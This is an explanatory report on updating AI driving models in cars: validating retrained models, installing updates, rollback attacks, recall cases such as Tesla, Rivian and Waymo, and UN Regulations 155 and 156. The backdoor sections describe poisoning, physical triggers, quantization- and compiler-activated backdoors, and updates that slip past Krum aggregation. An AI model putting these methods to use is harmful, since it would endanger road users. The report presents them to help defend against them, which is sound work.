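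These results show that cloud retraining can adapt a small model to unfamiliar images, but not that each new model is safe to install. The evaluation relies on validation loss and average precision, both of which can improve while some cases get worse, and it doesn't count negative flips. The main experiment could hardly have revealed them, since a model that starts at 0.6 percent gets very little right to begin with. A fairer test would start with a model that already works well on the new images. The published results also don't show whether the model still performed well on the Waymo images it was first trained on.

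The oracle also makes mistakes, and its average precision for people was only 0.45. If it misses a pedestrian, the system treats that part of the image as background and trains the car's model to miss the pedestrian too. Checking the new model against the oracle's own labels would not reveal the error.

The paper describes no test that a retrained model must pass before the system sends it to the car. At 30 frames a second, a camera takes 9,000 images in five minutes, which leaves no time for supervised driving between updates. It would be easier to add a shadow mode, in which the new model runs alongside the old one before taking control. Zhu and colleagues suggest running both models together for a smooth changeover, and the same setup could record where they disagree. Running two copies of the small model together on the Orin board took 5.03 milliseconds per image, compared with 4.7 for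 one alone.

Frequent retraining also gives outsiders a way to influence the model. The training images come from public roads, so someone who repeatedly places chosen objects in front of the cameras may affect what the next version learns.

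## Could a signed and tested update still hide harmful behaviour?

Someone who can influence what a driving model learns may be able to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger could be a pair of traffic cones, a patch of mud or a rider in a yellow helmet. Without the trigger, the model drives normally, so it passes its tests and the carmaker signs it. Deceptive signs and lasers, by contrast, exploit mistakes that a model makes without any tampering.

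### How a backdoor gets in

The usual method is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that link the trigger to a wrong answer. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), researchers taught a model to misplace lane boundaries whenever two traffic cones of a particular shape stood in a particular position. They had found no examples of this arrangement in common traffic datasets.

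A carmaker can also inherit a backdoor from a supplier's pretrained network. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a catalogue that lists 107 ways to attack a software supply chain and links them to 94 real incidents.

A dishonest employee can tamper with a model without going through a supplier. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the damage at $10 million. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*, ByteDance denied that figure and said the intern belonged to its advertising technology team. The reports describe sabotage, not a backdoor, but an intern from another team was apparently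 able to interfere with a training run.

Tests can reveal a backdoor only if they include the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one of every ten million camera frames. A test on a million frames has about a 10 percent chance of including it. If it did, engineers would see one extra error among the 40,000 that a model with 96 percent accuracy makes anyway. Counting negative flips doesn't help, because the backdoor changes nothing on ordinary frames. Shadow mode covers far more frames, but an attacker who has picked an unusual trigger can wait to use it until the model controls the car.

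### Triggers on the road

Cones in an exact position are an unreliable trigger because they look different as the car approaches. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used shapeless spots instead, so that mud on the road or the lens could activate the backdoor. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) then used an image generator to paint realistic mud or cones into the part of the road the model was most sensitive to. Some of the 2025 team work at the carmaker Changan.

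Poisoning 10 percent of the training images created a backdoor that made lanes disappear, shifted them sideways by 60 pixels or rotated them by 9 degrees. The table gives the results for the mud trigger on CULane, a collection of mostly urban driving images, with the success rate averaged over the three effects.

| Lane-detection model | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor, no trigger | Attack success |
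|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.01% | 74.20% | 76.41% |
| ADNet | 85.51% | 82.37% | 66.50% |
| SCNN | 69.75% | 68.75% | 70.74% |
| RESA | 78.98% | 77.39% | 73.39% |

A carmaker might notice a loss of three percentage points, as with ADNet, but only if it had a clean model for comparison. The team also photographed real cones by day and night in four closed-road environments. On these 100 images, the lane-shifting attack succeeded 57 percent of the time against LaneATT. The team did not test whether a car would have left its lane.

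*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes an attack on a world model, a network that predicts the next few frames of video. A second network, the action module, uses this prediction to choose the car's path. The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames of eight-frame clips but not the last four, so the world model learned to predict that such riders would vanish.

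Five percent of the clips used to fine-tune the world model were poisoned. The researchers then trained the action module only on clean data. When the rider appeared, the world model erased them and the action module failed to slow down in 86.2 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for a system without the backdoor. On ordinary clips, the backdoored system's path error was slightly lower than the clean system's. A carmaker that buys a poisoned world model and trains its own action module on clean data could therefore still end up with a dangerous car.

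This backdoor was not very precise. A rider in blue set it off 24.6 percent of the time and a yellow bicycle 31.4 percent, so a tester who staged encounters with various riders might notice something wrong. Shuai and colleagues tested one open-source system on recorded images and did not run it in a moving vehicle or a driving simulation.

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes end-to-end driving models that misbehave when nearby vehicles move in a particular pattern, so the trigger need not be an object. An attacker could produce the pattern with a few ordinary cars and leave nothing at the roadside for investigators to find.

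### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a customer could always find a backdoor in a model someone else had trained. They proved two results, both under cryptographic assumptions.

The first applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse). The dishonest trainer adds a small circuit that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit replaces the model's answer with whatever the trainer wants. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. No amount of testing would reveal the backdoor, though an engineer who examined the weights might recognise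 the extra circuit.

In the second result, even full access to the weights and training data doesn't help. It covers a simple network that computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer picks the lists of numbers $g_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer picks a secret key $k$ and chooses each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding $k$ to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign and therefore the decision. An inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to tell these $g_i$ from random ones. Cryptographers believe such problems are hard, and ML-DSA signatures rely on the same family of problems.

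The theorem shows only that undetectable backdoors can exist, so real ones may still be detectable. The second result covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first set of numbers stays random. Training changes all of a driving network's many layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden structure would survive that. Their backdoors also need precise changes to the input, which are easy to make in a loan application but hard to deliver through a camera in the rain. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes could make the signature version less brittle.

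An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power than one who controls the training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter only through the labels of training examples. If a training procedure can learn the trigger rule from, say, 1,000 labelled examples, then a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this.

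The defender still has to get those examples. If a carmaker has kept its training data, the attacker's examples are in that data, but the carmaker doesn't know which ones they are. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule and doesn't provide a way to discover that a backdoor exists.

### Backdoors that appear after testing

Some backdoors are inactive in the trained model and start working only in the deployed artefact, for example when its weights are rounded. With the scale of about 0.0039 used earlier, every weight between roughly 0.1201 and 0.1240 becomes the whole number 31. An attacker can train a harmful model, work out the range for each weight, and then retrain the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The full-precision model passes its tests, but rounding turns it back into the harmful one.

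In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the models never confused friend and enemy in the tests, but after compression they did so in up to 85 percent of cases. The effect varied with the compression method, so an attacker who guesses the method wrongly may fail. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes a similar backdoor in a small image classifier, which was dormant at 32 bits and worked more than 90 percent of the time at 8 bits.

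A tampered compression tool may itself add the harmful behaviour. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that starts with a clean model and changes only whether the tool rounds each weight up or down. For example, a weight of 0.1234 is 31.3 steps on the scale, so a normal tool rounds it to 31, but a tampered one might round it to 32. Across many weights, these choices created a backdoor that worked nearly 100 percent of the time in most tests. One network lost only 0.8 percent in accuracy.

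Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can activate a backdoor in a model. Compilers reorder sums to make them faster, and the order affects rounding. On a computer that keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 if it adds from left to right, because each 4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, the answer is 1,010. In real networks the differences are typically less than a millionth. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) designed models in which such a difference determines whether a backdoor activates.

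In one study, researchers tested backdoored image classifiers, six in all, with three unmodified compilers. Before compilation, the backdoor's trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked at least 96 percent of the time. In a further test on one small network, it worked 100 percent of the time with TensorRT, which XPeng used for some versions of its driving model. The researchers also made a backdoor that worked with one compiler on a GPU but not in the other five settings they tested. These were small classifiers, and nobody seems to have shown the same attack on a driving model.

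This is another reason to sign and test the exact file that cars will run. Comparing that file with the trained model on ordinary images is not enough, because the two agreed on more than 99.9 percent of them in these experiments. Engineers also need to scan the trained model for backdoors before compressing it, because a scan of the compressed file alone can miss them. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that 8-bit compression defeated every defence tested, while the backdoors still worked more than 99 percent of the time.

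A second team can also repeat the compression with its own copy of the tool and compare the rounded weights. This would expose tampered rounding, but not a model designed to become harmful when compressed with an untampered tool.

### Learning from the fleet

In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends the maker only the resulting changes to the weights. This keeps video in the car, unlike AdaptAV, but it also prevents the maker from inspecting the training data. The server usually averages the changes, giving each car $k$ a share according to its number of examples $n_k$:

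$$\Delta = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Suppose seven cars with equal amounts of data each propose a change to one weight. Five honest cars send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02. If attackers control the other two cars and send 10 from each, the average of all seven rises to 3.59. An attacker who knows the number of cars can multiply their change to offset the averaging.

Robust aggregation tries to limit this influence. One well-known rule, Krum, picks the single update closest to its neighbours. If there are $n$ cars and the maker expects at most $f$ attackers, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and chooses the update with the lowest total. Here $n$ is 7 and $f$ is 2, so it uses three neighbours:

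| Update | Score if both attackers send 10 | Score if both attackers send 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | **0.09** | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Each attacker's | 153.17 | **0.05** |

Krum rejects the crude attack and selects 0.9. But if the attackers both submit 1.3, each one's nearest neighbour is the other, at a distance of zero, so Krum selects their update, even though there are no more attackers than the rule allows for. This moves the weight only a little, but the attackers can repeat it in every round.

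A real update contains millions of numbers, so a harmful change to a few of them may hardly affect the total distance. Honest cars also differ more than in this example, since some drive in snow and others in deserts. This makes harmful updates harder to detect, and Krum may discard the update from the only car that has learned about snow. If attackers control more cars than the maker expected, perhaps through a flaw that the whole fleet shares, Krum offers no guarantee.

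Published designs for connected cars are mostly proposals. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (Puppala, 2026) tested a system for predicting repairs and detecting malicious updates, using synthetic data for 240 simulated devices. The system caught 84 percent of simulated intrusions when a fifth of the participants were hostile. The paper also cites research in which attackers evaded robust aggregation by adapting to it. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes using Krum or a median to combine updates from cars that detect false radio messages, but presents no simulation or test. Neither design trains a driving model. There seems to be no public evidence that a carmaker uses federated learning to update the driving networks in cars it has sold.

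### Finding or preventing a backdoor

Records of where data came from help a carmaker exclude unknown sources and, after an attack, find every model trained on the same images, but they can't reveal poisoned examples. Inspecting the images may not reveal them either. When Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to find anomalies in 100 poisoned images, it flagged 6 percent of those with cones and 3 percent of those with mud.

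Trigger search analyses a trained model to find a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong answer. This suits a classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern. A driving model outputs a path rather than a category, and its trigger might be the movement of three other cars, so the search would have to cover far more possibilities.

Fine-tuning on clean data may weaken a backdoor without anyone having to find it, though the results vary widely. It reduced the compiler backdoor's success rate from about 100 percent to between 5 and 24 percent, but the lane-shifting attack's only from 74 to 64 percent. Liao and colleagues also tried removing 400 of the 512 neurons in one layer, which cut the attack's success rate to 16 percent but lowered accuracy on clean images from 74 to 21 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker could in theory rewrite any network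 so that further training by the standard method doesn't change it at all, although a carmaker would probably notice that the training had no effect.

If a supplier only provides computing power, the carmaker can specify the training program and supply the random numbers itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest combining this with a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the program correctly, though producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The combination would rule out their second kind of backdoor, but not poisoned data. It also doesn't suit a supplier hired for its expertise.

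A second model, built by another team from different data, is unlikely to respond to the same trigger. The car could run both models and slow down if they suddenly disagreed. The driving computer would need enough capacity to run both, and the models would have to be independent. Two teams that start from the same public network could inherit the same backdoor, as the action module in BadDreamer did. There seem to be no published tests of this defence against backdoors in driving models.

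Two-person control means that no one can change the training data, the training code or the compression tools without a colleague's approval. It is cheap and would make an attack by a lone insider much harder. Many carmakers may already require several signatures for a release, but any backdoor added during development would already be in the file by then. The second person has to be involved from the time the data arrives and read what they approve. Even then, two honest reviewers can unknowingly accept poisoned images from a supplier.

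## How is an update installed, and what happens if it goes wrong?

After testing and signing version 8 of its perception model, the carmaker has to replace version 7 in cars that their owners need the next morning. The download can run in the background while the car is in use and resume if the connection drops. Installation is riskier because it changes how the car behaves on its next trip, and a power failure halfway through could leave a computer with neither model.

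### From download to first drive

A careful installation has six steps:

1. The car confirms that it is parked and has enough battery charge.
2. It checks the signatures and makes sure that every part of the update suits its hardware and the other parts.
3. It writes the new version to a spare storage area, leaving the old one untouched.
4. It restarts from the spare area.
5. The driving computer runs the new model on stored inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.
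6. If everything matches, the car marks the new version as confirmed. If any step fails, the car goes back to the old version.

Carmakers set different conditions for step 1. *Current Implementations of Over-the-Air Updates* (Bowden and Chandler, 2024) compared several 2022 models. For updates that prevent driving, Ford's F-150 had to have its ignition off and its doors closed, after at least 30 minutes of driving to charge the battery. Rivian's R1S needed more than 35 miles of range and could not be fast charging. Subaru advised Outback owners to leave the engine idling outdoors. According to Consumer Reports' *OTA Car Software Updates*, some updates take a few minutes and others take 90. Robotaxi operators can update cars when they return to the depot, though Bhattacharjee and Shi note that updating a large fleet may still take days or weeks.

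The parts checked in step 2 have to change together, so if one computer in the car fails to update, the others have to return to their previous versions.

The spare storage area in step 3 is often called an A/B partition. The car runs from area A while it writes to area B, so a power failure during writing damages only the copy not in use. The car then switches areas by changing one small record of which area to start from. Two copies of a model with seven billion 4-bit weights take up 7 gigabytes, which a driving computer can usually spare. Many small ECUs have room for only one copy of their software, and a failure during writing can leave them unable to start.

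The new version may also crash too early to report a problem. To guard against this, the start-up program can give it, say, three attempts to start. If the new version hasn't confirmed by then that it is working, the program starts the old one.

Automatic recovery sometimes fails. Bowden and Chandler describe a mode in which a BMW X5 can't be driven after recovery fails, and BMW advises owners to park away from traffic before starting an update. In February 2026, Volkswagen sent its dealers a revised procedure, *OUE7 / SW Level 3.8.11 Dealer Recovery Process*, for cars with a failed OTA update.

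### Checking that the model works

After step 3, the car can hash the new file and report that it has version 8. The hash shows that the right data is in storage, but not that the model runs correctly. The accelerator might be unable to run one of the network's operations, leaving it to a general-purpose core that is far too slow, or the code that prepares the images might swap the red and blue channels. Neither fault would necessarily crash the software, and a car with either one would report the same hash as a healthy car.

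A maintenance record can be even less reliable than a hash. According to Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V369* (2026), the company recalled 257,868 Focus cars in 2026 because dealers had recorded an earlier software repair as complete when it might not have been installed correctly. Manufacturers file a Part 573 report with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, when they recall a product. Carscoops' *Ford’s Recalling A Quarter-Million Cars Because It Can’t Recall If It Fixed* (2026) traces the problem to a change of service tools, during which dealers may have marked some repairs complete without installing the software.

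Ford began auditing its software repairs in December 2024. According to Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V376*, the service tool's data matched the required software for most vehicles but not all. Ford's repeat recalls covered more than 387,000 vehicles in total (Hughes, 2026, *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles*). The Focus repair involved engine software and no learned model, but a carmaker could make the same mistake with a driving network if it counted completed tasks instead of checking the software installed in the cars.

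The trial run in step 5 tests the model itself. Before release, engineers run the deployed artefact on a reference computer and save its output $y_i$ for each stored scene $i$. The car then calculates its own output $\hat{y}_i$ and measures the time $t_i$ that it takes. The model passes if

$$\max_i |\hat{y}_i - y_i| \leq \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i t_i \leq T$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest acceptable difference and $T$ is the longest acceptable delay. With the same file and the same type of chip, $\delta$ can be very small. At 12 trajectories a second, 240 scenes would take 20 seconds. The stored images should enter the software at the same point as camera images, or the test would miss a fault in the code that prepares images.

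A trial run can't show that the model drives well. If version 8 misses cyclists in heavy rain, it misses them on both the car and the reference computer, so the outputs still match. The stored images also come from another car's camera, so they can't show whether this car's camera is calibrated correctly. To check that, the car could run the old and new models on live images and look for disagreements.

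Some faults appear only on the road, so Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend monitoring the car after activation and automatically restoring the old version if the car's measurements cross a threshold. They also suggest a conservative backup controller for when the model seems to be failing. A car at 100 km/h needs this backup because it can't restart its driving computer to change models.

### Reverting and rollback attacks

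A deliberate reversion and a rollback attack both leave the car running an old, validly signed version, so the car needs more than the signature to tell them apart.

One solution is a version counter that can't be turned back, such as a row of one-time fuses on the chip. Every release carries a security number, and secure boot won't start a release whose number is below the counter. If versions 7 and 8 both have security number 3, the car can switch between them freely. If version 8 fixes an exploitable flaw, the carmaker gives it number 4 instead. Once the counter reaches 4, an attacker can't bring version 7 back.

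The car should raise the counter only after it has confirmed version 8. If it raises the counter before the trial run and version 8 then fails, secure boot will also refuse version 7, and the car will have nothing to start. However, waiting allows an attacker who can make every trial run fail, perhaps by cutting the power, to keep the car on the flawed version 7. The carmaker should investigate repeated failures as a possible attack as well as a technical fault.

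A serious fault may emerge weeks after confirmation, when the counter is already at 4. The carmaker can then issue a signed permission to return to an earlier version. This short message contains the car's serial number, the version it may start, and a random number the car has just generated. The serial number prevents anyone from using the permission on another car. The car keeps the random number in protected memory and erases it when it confirms a newer version, so nobody can reuse the permission later.

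For 100,000 cars, the carmaker would need 100,000 permissions, so in practice a server would sign them automatically. Anyone who stole that server's key could send the whole fleet back to the flawed version. To reduce the damage, the car can have a second, lower limit that no permission overrides.

With Uptane's release counter, the carmaker can instead release the old model again under a higher number. Before sending out version 8, it could combine version 7's weights with the repaired software around them, test the combination and sign it as version 9. Cars would get version 9 only if version 8 failed. This needs no exception to the rollback check, and nobody has to fetch the offline keys at short notice. The extra testing is wasted if version 8 works, and the method doesn't help if the flaw is in the old weights.

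### How many cars should get it first

In a staged release, the carmaker sends an update to a small share of cars and widens it if no fault appears. Suppose the update has a fault that causes $\lambda$ dangerous events per kilometre. As in the calculation of death-free miles, a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one event takes about $3/\lambda$ kilometres. If $N$ cars each drive $d$ kilometres a day, the number of days is

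$$t \approx \frac{3}{\lambda N d}$$

A fault that causes one event per million kilometres takes 3 million kilometres to find. If each car drives 40 kilometres a day, 1,000 cars cover that distance in about 75 days and 10,000 cars in 7.5 days.

This assumes that events occur independently and at a steady rate, and that the first cars drive in the same conditions as the rest. A group that gets the update in July will not reveal a fault that occurs only on snow. It also assumes that drivers or software detect every event. If they detect only one in ten, 1,000 cars need 750 days, or about two years.

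The calculation also assumes that a single event is enough to blame the update, which is seldom true of a driving model. Suppose the old model already brakes for no reason once every 100,000 kilometres, and the new one does so 10 percent more often. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting the increase, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the carmaker needs about 110 million kilometres of driving, enough for the old model to produce about 1,100 such events. That would take 1,000 cars seven and a half years, or 100,000 cars four weeks. A small first stage can therefore catch new and striking faults, but is too small to show that a model has become slightly worse.

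A larger first stage finds a fault in fewer days, but the cars together still cover a million kilometres on average before the first event. The size of the group has more effect on how many events follow. If the carmaker takes five days to recognise the first event and stop the update, 1,000 cars will cause another 0.2 events on average, 10,000 will cause 2, and a million will cause 200.

A carmaker can also limit the risk by restricting where and when the first cars use the new model. Bhattacharjee and Shi suggest activating it gradually by city, weather and time of day.

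### Updates that went wrong

| Update | Vehicles | How the fault came to light | Recovery | Learned model involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla driver assistance, October 2021 | 11,728 | Drivers' reports the next morning | Fix began about a day and a half after release | Yes, but its weights were not the cause |
| Rivian infotainment, November 2023 | 1,463 | Rivian noticed within two hours | Fix after two days, all vehicles after six | No |
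| Jeep hybrid, October 2025 | 24,238 | Drivers' complaints over several days | Temporary fix within a week | No |
| Waymo school buses, from August 2025 | 3,067 | Waymo's monitoring | Eight weeks from the first known event, but violations continued | Probably |
| Tesla rear-view camera, 2026 | 218,868 | Tesla's engineers | Fix began the next day | Apparently not |

On November 13, 2023, Rivian sent out an update that disabled the infotainment system, and with it the controls for clearing the windscreen. Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious* quotes Wassim Bensaid, Rivian's head of software engineering, who blamed a "fat finger" for sending out the wrong build with the wrong security certificates. The intended build had been through beta testing. According to Rivian's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023), the company cancelled the update within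 two hours, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it.

Rivian could have caught the mistake by comparing the hash of the outgoing file with that of the tested one. It could also have programmed each vehicle to restore its old version automatically if a start-up check found that the screen wasn't working.

The Jeep fault was more dangerous. The update to the telematics unit could keep it from communicating properly with the computer that controls the hybrid drive. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) from FCA US, Jeep's US manufacturer, that computer could reset itself while the car was moving, and the car could lose power without warning. The company opened an investigation on October 14, 2025, the same day NHTSA called to say it had received more than 200 complaints. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. It made a temporary fix by changing a setting on its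 servers, and was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on October 17.

A parked Jeep could have passed every installation check because the danger appeared when the car was being driven. To detect it, engineers would have had to test the two computers together on the road or on a test bench that simulated driving. A staged release would also have helped. The company received 111 customer assistance records in five days. If all 24,238 cars had the update throughout and drove 40 kilometres a day, that is one record per 44,000 kilometres. At that rate, a first group of 1,000 cars would have had a 95 percent chance of producing at least one record in just over three days.

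A faulty Tesla update in 2021 affected the car's neural networks. Late on October 23, Tesla sent firmware containing version 10.3 of its driver-assistance software to a limited group of early users. The driving computer has two chips, and one of them sleeps in certain parking modes. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the new firmware disrupted communication between the chips when the sleeping chip woke up. The video networks on that chip then ran inconsistently and calculated negative velocities for nearby vehicles, which could cause false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking.

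Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On cars that had, Tesla switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. Engineers found the cause that evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Tesla received 39 reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes.

Even perfect weights would not have prevented the braking. A trial run straight after installation would probably have missed the fault because both chips would have been awake. Tesla needed a test that put the computer to sleep, woke it and then checked the networks' output. Releasing the update to an early-access group first limited the fault to fewer than 12,000 cars, but a group of 1,000 would probably have been large enough. If each car drove 40 kilometres a day, 39 reports in two days is about one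 per 24,000 kilometres. At that rate, 1,000 cars would very likely reveal the fault within two days.

The Tesla fault of 2026 affected many more cars, 218,868 according to Quartz (2026). Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* describes a software version that could leave the rear-view image blank for up to 11 seconds after the driver selected reverse. The affected cars had Hardware 3, the older Tesla driving computer. Basenor's *Tesla 'Recall' for Rearview Camera Delay Is Just a Software Fix*, a company blog post and the only source for the dates, reports that Tesla found the fault on April 10 and began sending a correction the next day. Repeatedly timing how long the image took to appear on each generation of hardware would probably have exposed the delay before release.

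None of these four recalls involved a known crash. But Consumer Reports mentions a Volvo XC90 driver who crashed in May 2025 after an update affected the braking.

### Waymo and the school buses

The Waymo case is the closest to a faulty new driving model. US drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's software is also designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterward, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The report doesn't state whether the prediction method is a neural network, but a modern system of this kind probably uses one.

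The rule about not blocking buses was older than the release, but Waymo found that it caused this behaviour only with the new predictions. Waymo could have caught this negative flip by running both versions through simulated encounters with stopped school buses, provided that the buses stayed stopped for longer than the car would wait.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on September 22, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated its cars in stages between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

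A small first stage of the rollout would have been a poor way to find this fault. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week at the time, so 12 citations in 51 days is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, the whole fleet would have had to drive for nearly two weeks to have a 95 percent chance of at least one citation, and a tenth of the fleet would have needed over four months. Waymo found the fault sooner because it looked for the behaviour itself instead of waiting for police citations.

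Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This preliminary account comes from the US accident investigator NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Tests of the software alone could not have caught this error, because the software stopped correctly and a person gave the wrong answer. Waymo could prevent a repeat by requiring the car to wait whenever it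 detects an extended stop arm, whatever the remote worker answers.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Removing the identified cause was therefore not enough, and Waymo needed to keep counting violations of every kind after the update. The later incidents don't prove that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the inquiry came 51 weeks after the repair. Even if the fix had prevented three quarters of the incidents per week, most would still have come after it.

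Waymo handled two other faults in 2026 by restricting where its cars drove while it developed a remedy. One fault meant that cars might enter standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps, and NHTSA records that all affected vehicles had this temporary update by April 20. The other meant that cars might enter closed construction zones, so Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA. Such restrictions can work even when every earlier software version has the same fault. They are easier for a company that runs its own taxis than for a carmaker, which can switch off a driving function remotely but can't keep its customers off flooded roads.

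## What do regulators require of AI and updates in cars?

No US authority had to approve the release that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses. American law lets companies certify their own vehicles, and the government mostly steps in after something goes wrong. Europe and Japan use type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. China also requires approval before sale. These systems date from a time when a car left the factory in its final form, but a carmaker that replaces the driving model every six months keeps changing what the authority approved.

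### Cybersecurity: UN Regulation 155

The European Union takes many of its vehicle rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum has members well beyond Europe. Countries that apply a UNECE regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. UNECE Regulations 155, on cybersecurity, and 156, on software updates, have applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

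UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a carmaker to have a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for finding risks, testing protections, managing suppliers and responding to attacks. An authority examines the company first, inspecting these processes and issuing a certificate that lasts at most three years.

The authority then examines each vehicle type. The carmaker must assess the risks to the vehicle type, protect against them and test the protections. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the carmaker rated high, so the carmaker's own ratings strongly influence what the authority tests. Some ISO/SAE 21434 methods always rate physical attacks as least feasible. A carmaker that uses one of them may class a voltage attack on its driving computer as a low risk, and the authority may never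 try that attack.

An annex lists threats that every carmaker must consider. Several match attacks on driving models closely:

| Threat in the annex | What it could mean for a driving model |
|---|---|
| Replayed messages that downgrade an ECU's software | A rollback to a version that misreads signs |
| Software manipulated before an intact update process | A backdoor planted during training |
| Compromise of the software provider's keys | A forged model with a valid signature |
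| An attack that blocks the update server | A fleet that stays on a flawed model |
| Extraction of proprietary software | Copied weights |
| Debugging ports left over from development | A way to read the weights or the keys |
| Cryptography that is about to become obsolete | Elliptic-curve signatures in a car that lasts until 2045 |

The annex does not name poisoned training data or doctored road signs, but the carmaker can't ignore them because it must also consider "any other relevant risk". It has to identify both threats itself, and no prescribed test exists for either.

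After approval, the carmaker must keep watching for attacks on cars in use and report to the authority at least once a year. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the reports or the response are inadequate. The management system must cover a vehicle type until the last car of that type is off the road. It is less clear who can enforce this for a 15-year-old car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a submission to a UN working party in May 2026 requested guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends.

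### Updates: UN Regulation 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) follows the same pattern, requiring a certificate for the company's software update management system and an approval for each vehicle type. The company must be able to identify every software version and the data for checking its integrity, determine which parts depend on each other, and confirm that an update is compatible with the cars receiving it. For each update, it must record the purpose, the systems affected, the conditions for installation and confirmation that the update passed its tests. A carmaker that releases a new driving model every six months could send out six under a single three-year certificate.

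The car has duties of its own:

- **Integrity.** It must protect updates against tampering and reasonably prevent invalid ones. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, so a carmaker can use Uptane or something much simpler if the authority accepts it.
- **Vehicle state.** It needs enough power to finish the update or recover from a failure. If installation would be unsafe during a drive, the car must make driving impossible until it ends. After a failed update, the car must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.
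- **Information.** The user must be able to learn beforehand why the update is coming, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions will be unavailable, and afterwards whether it worked.

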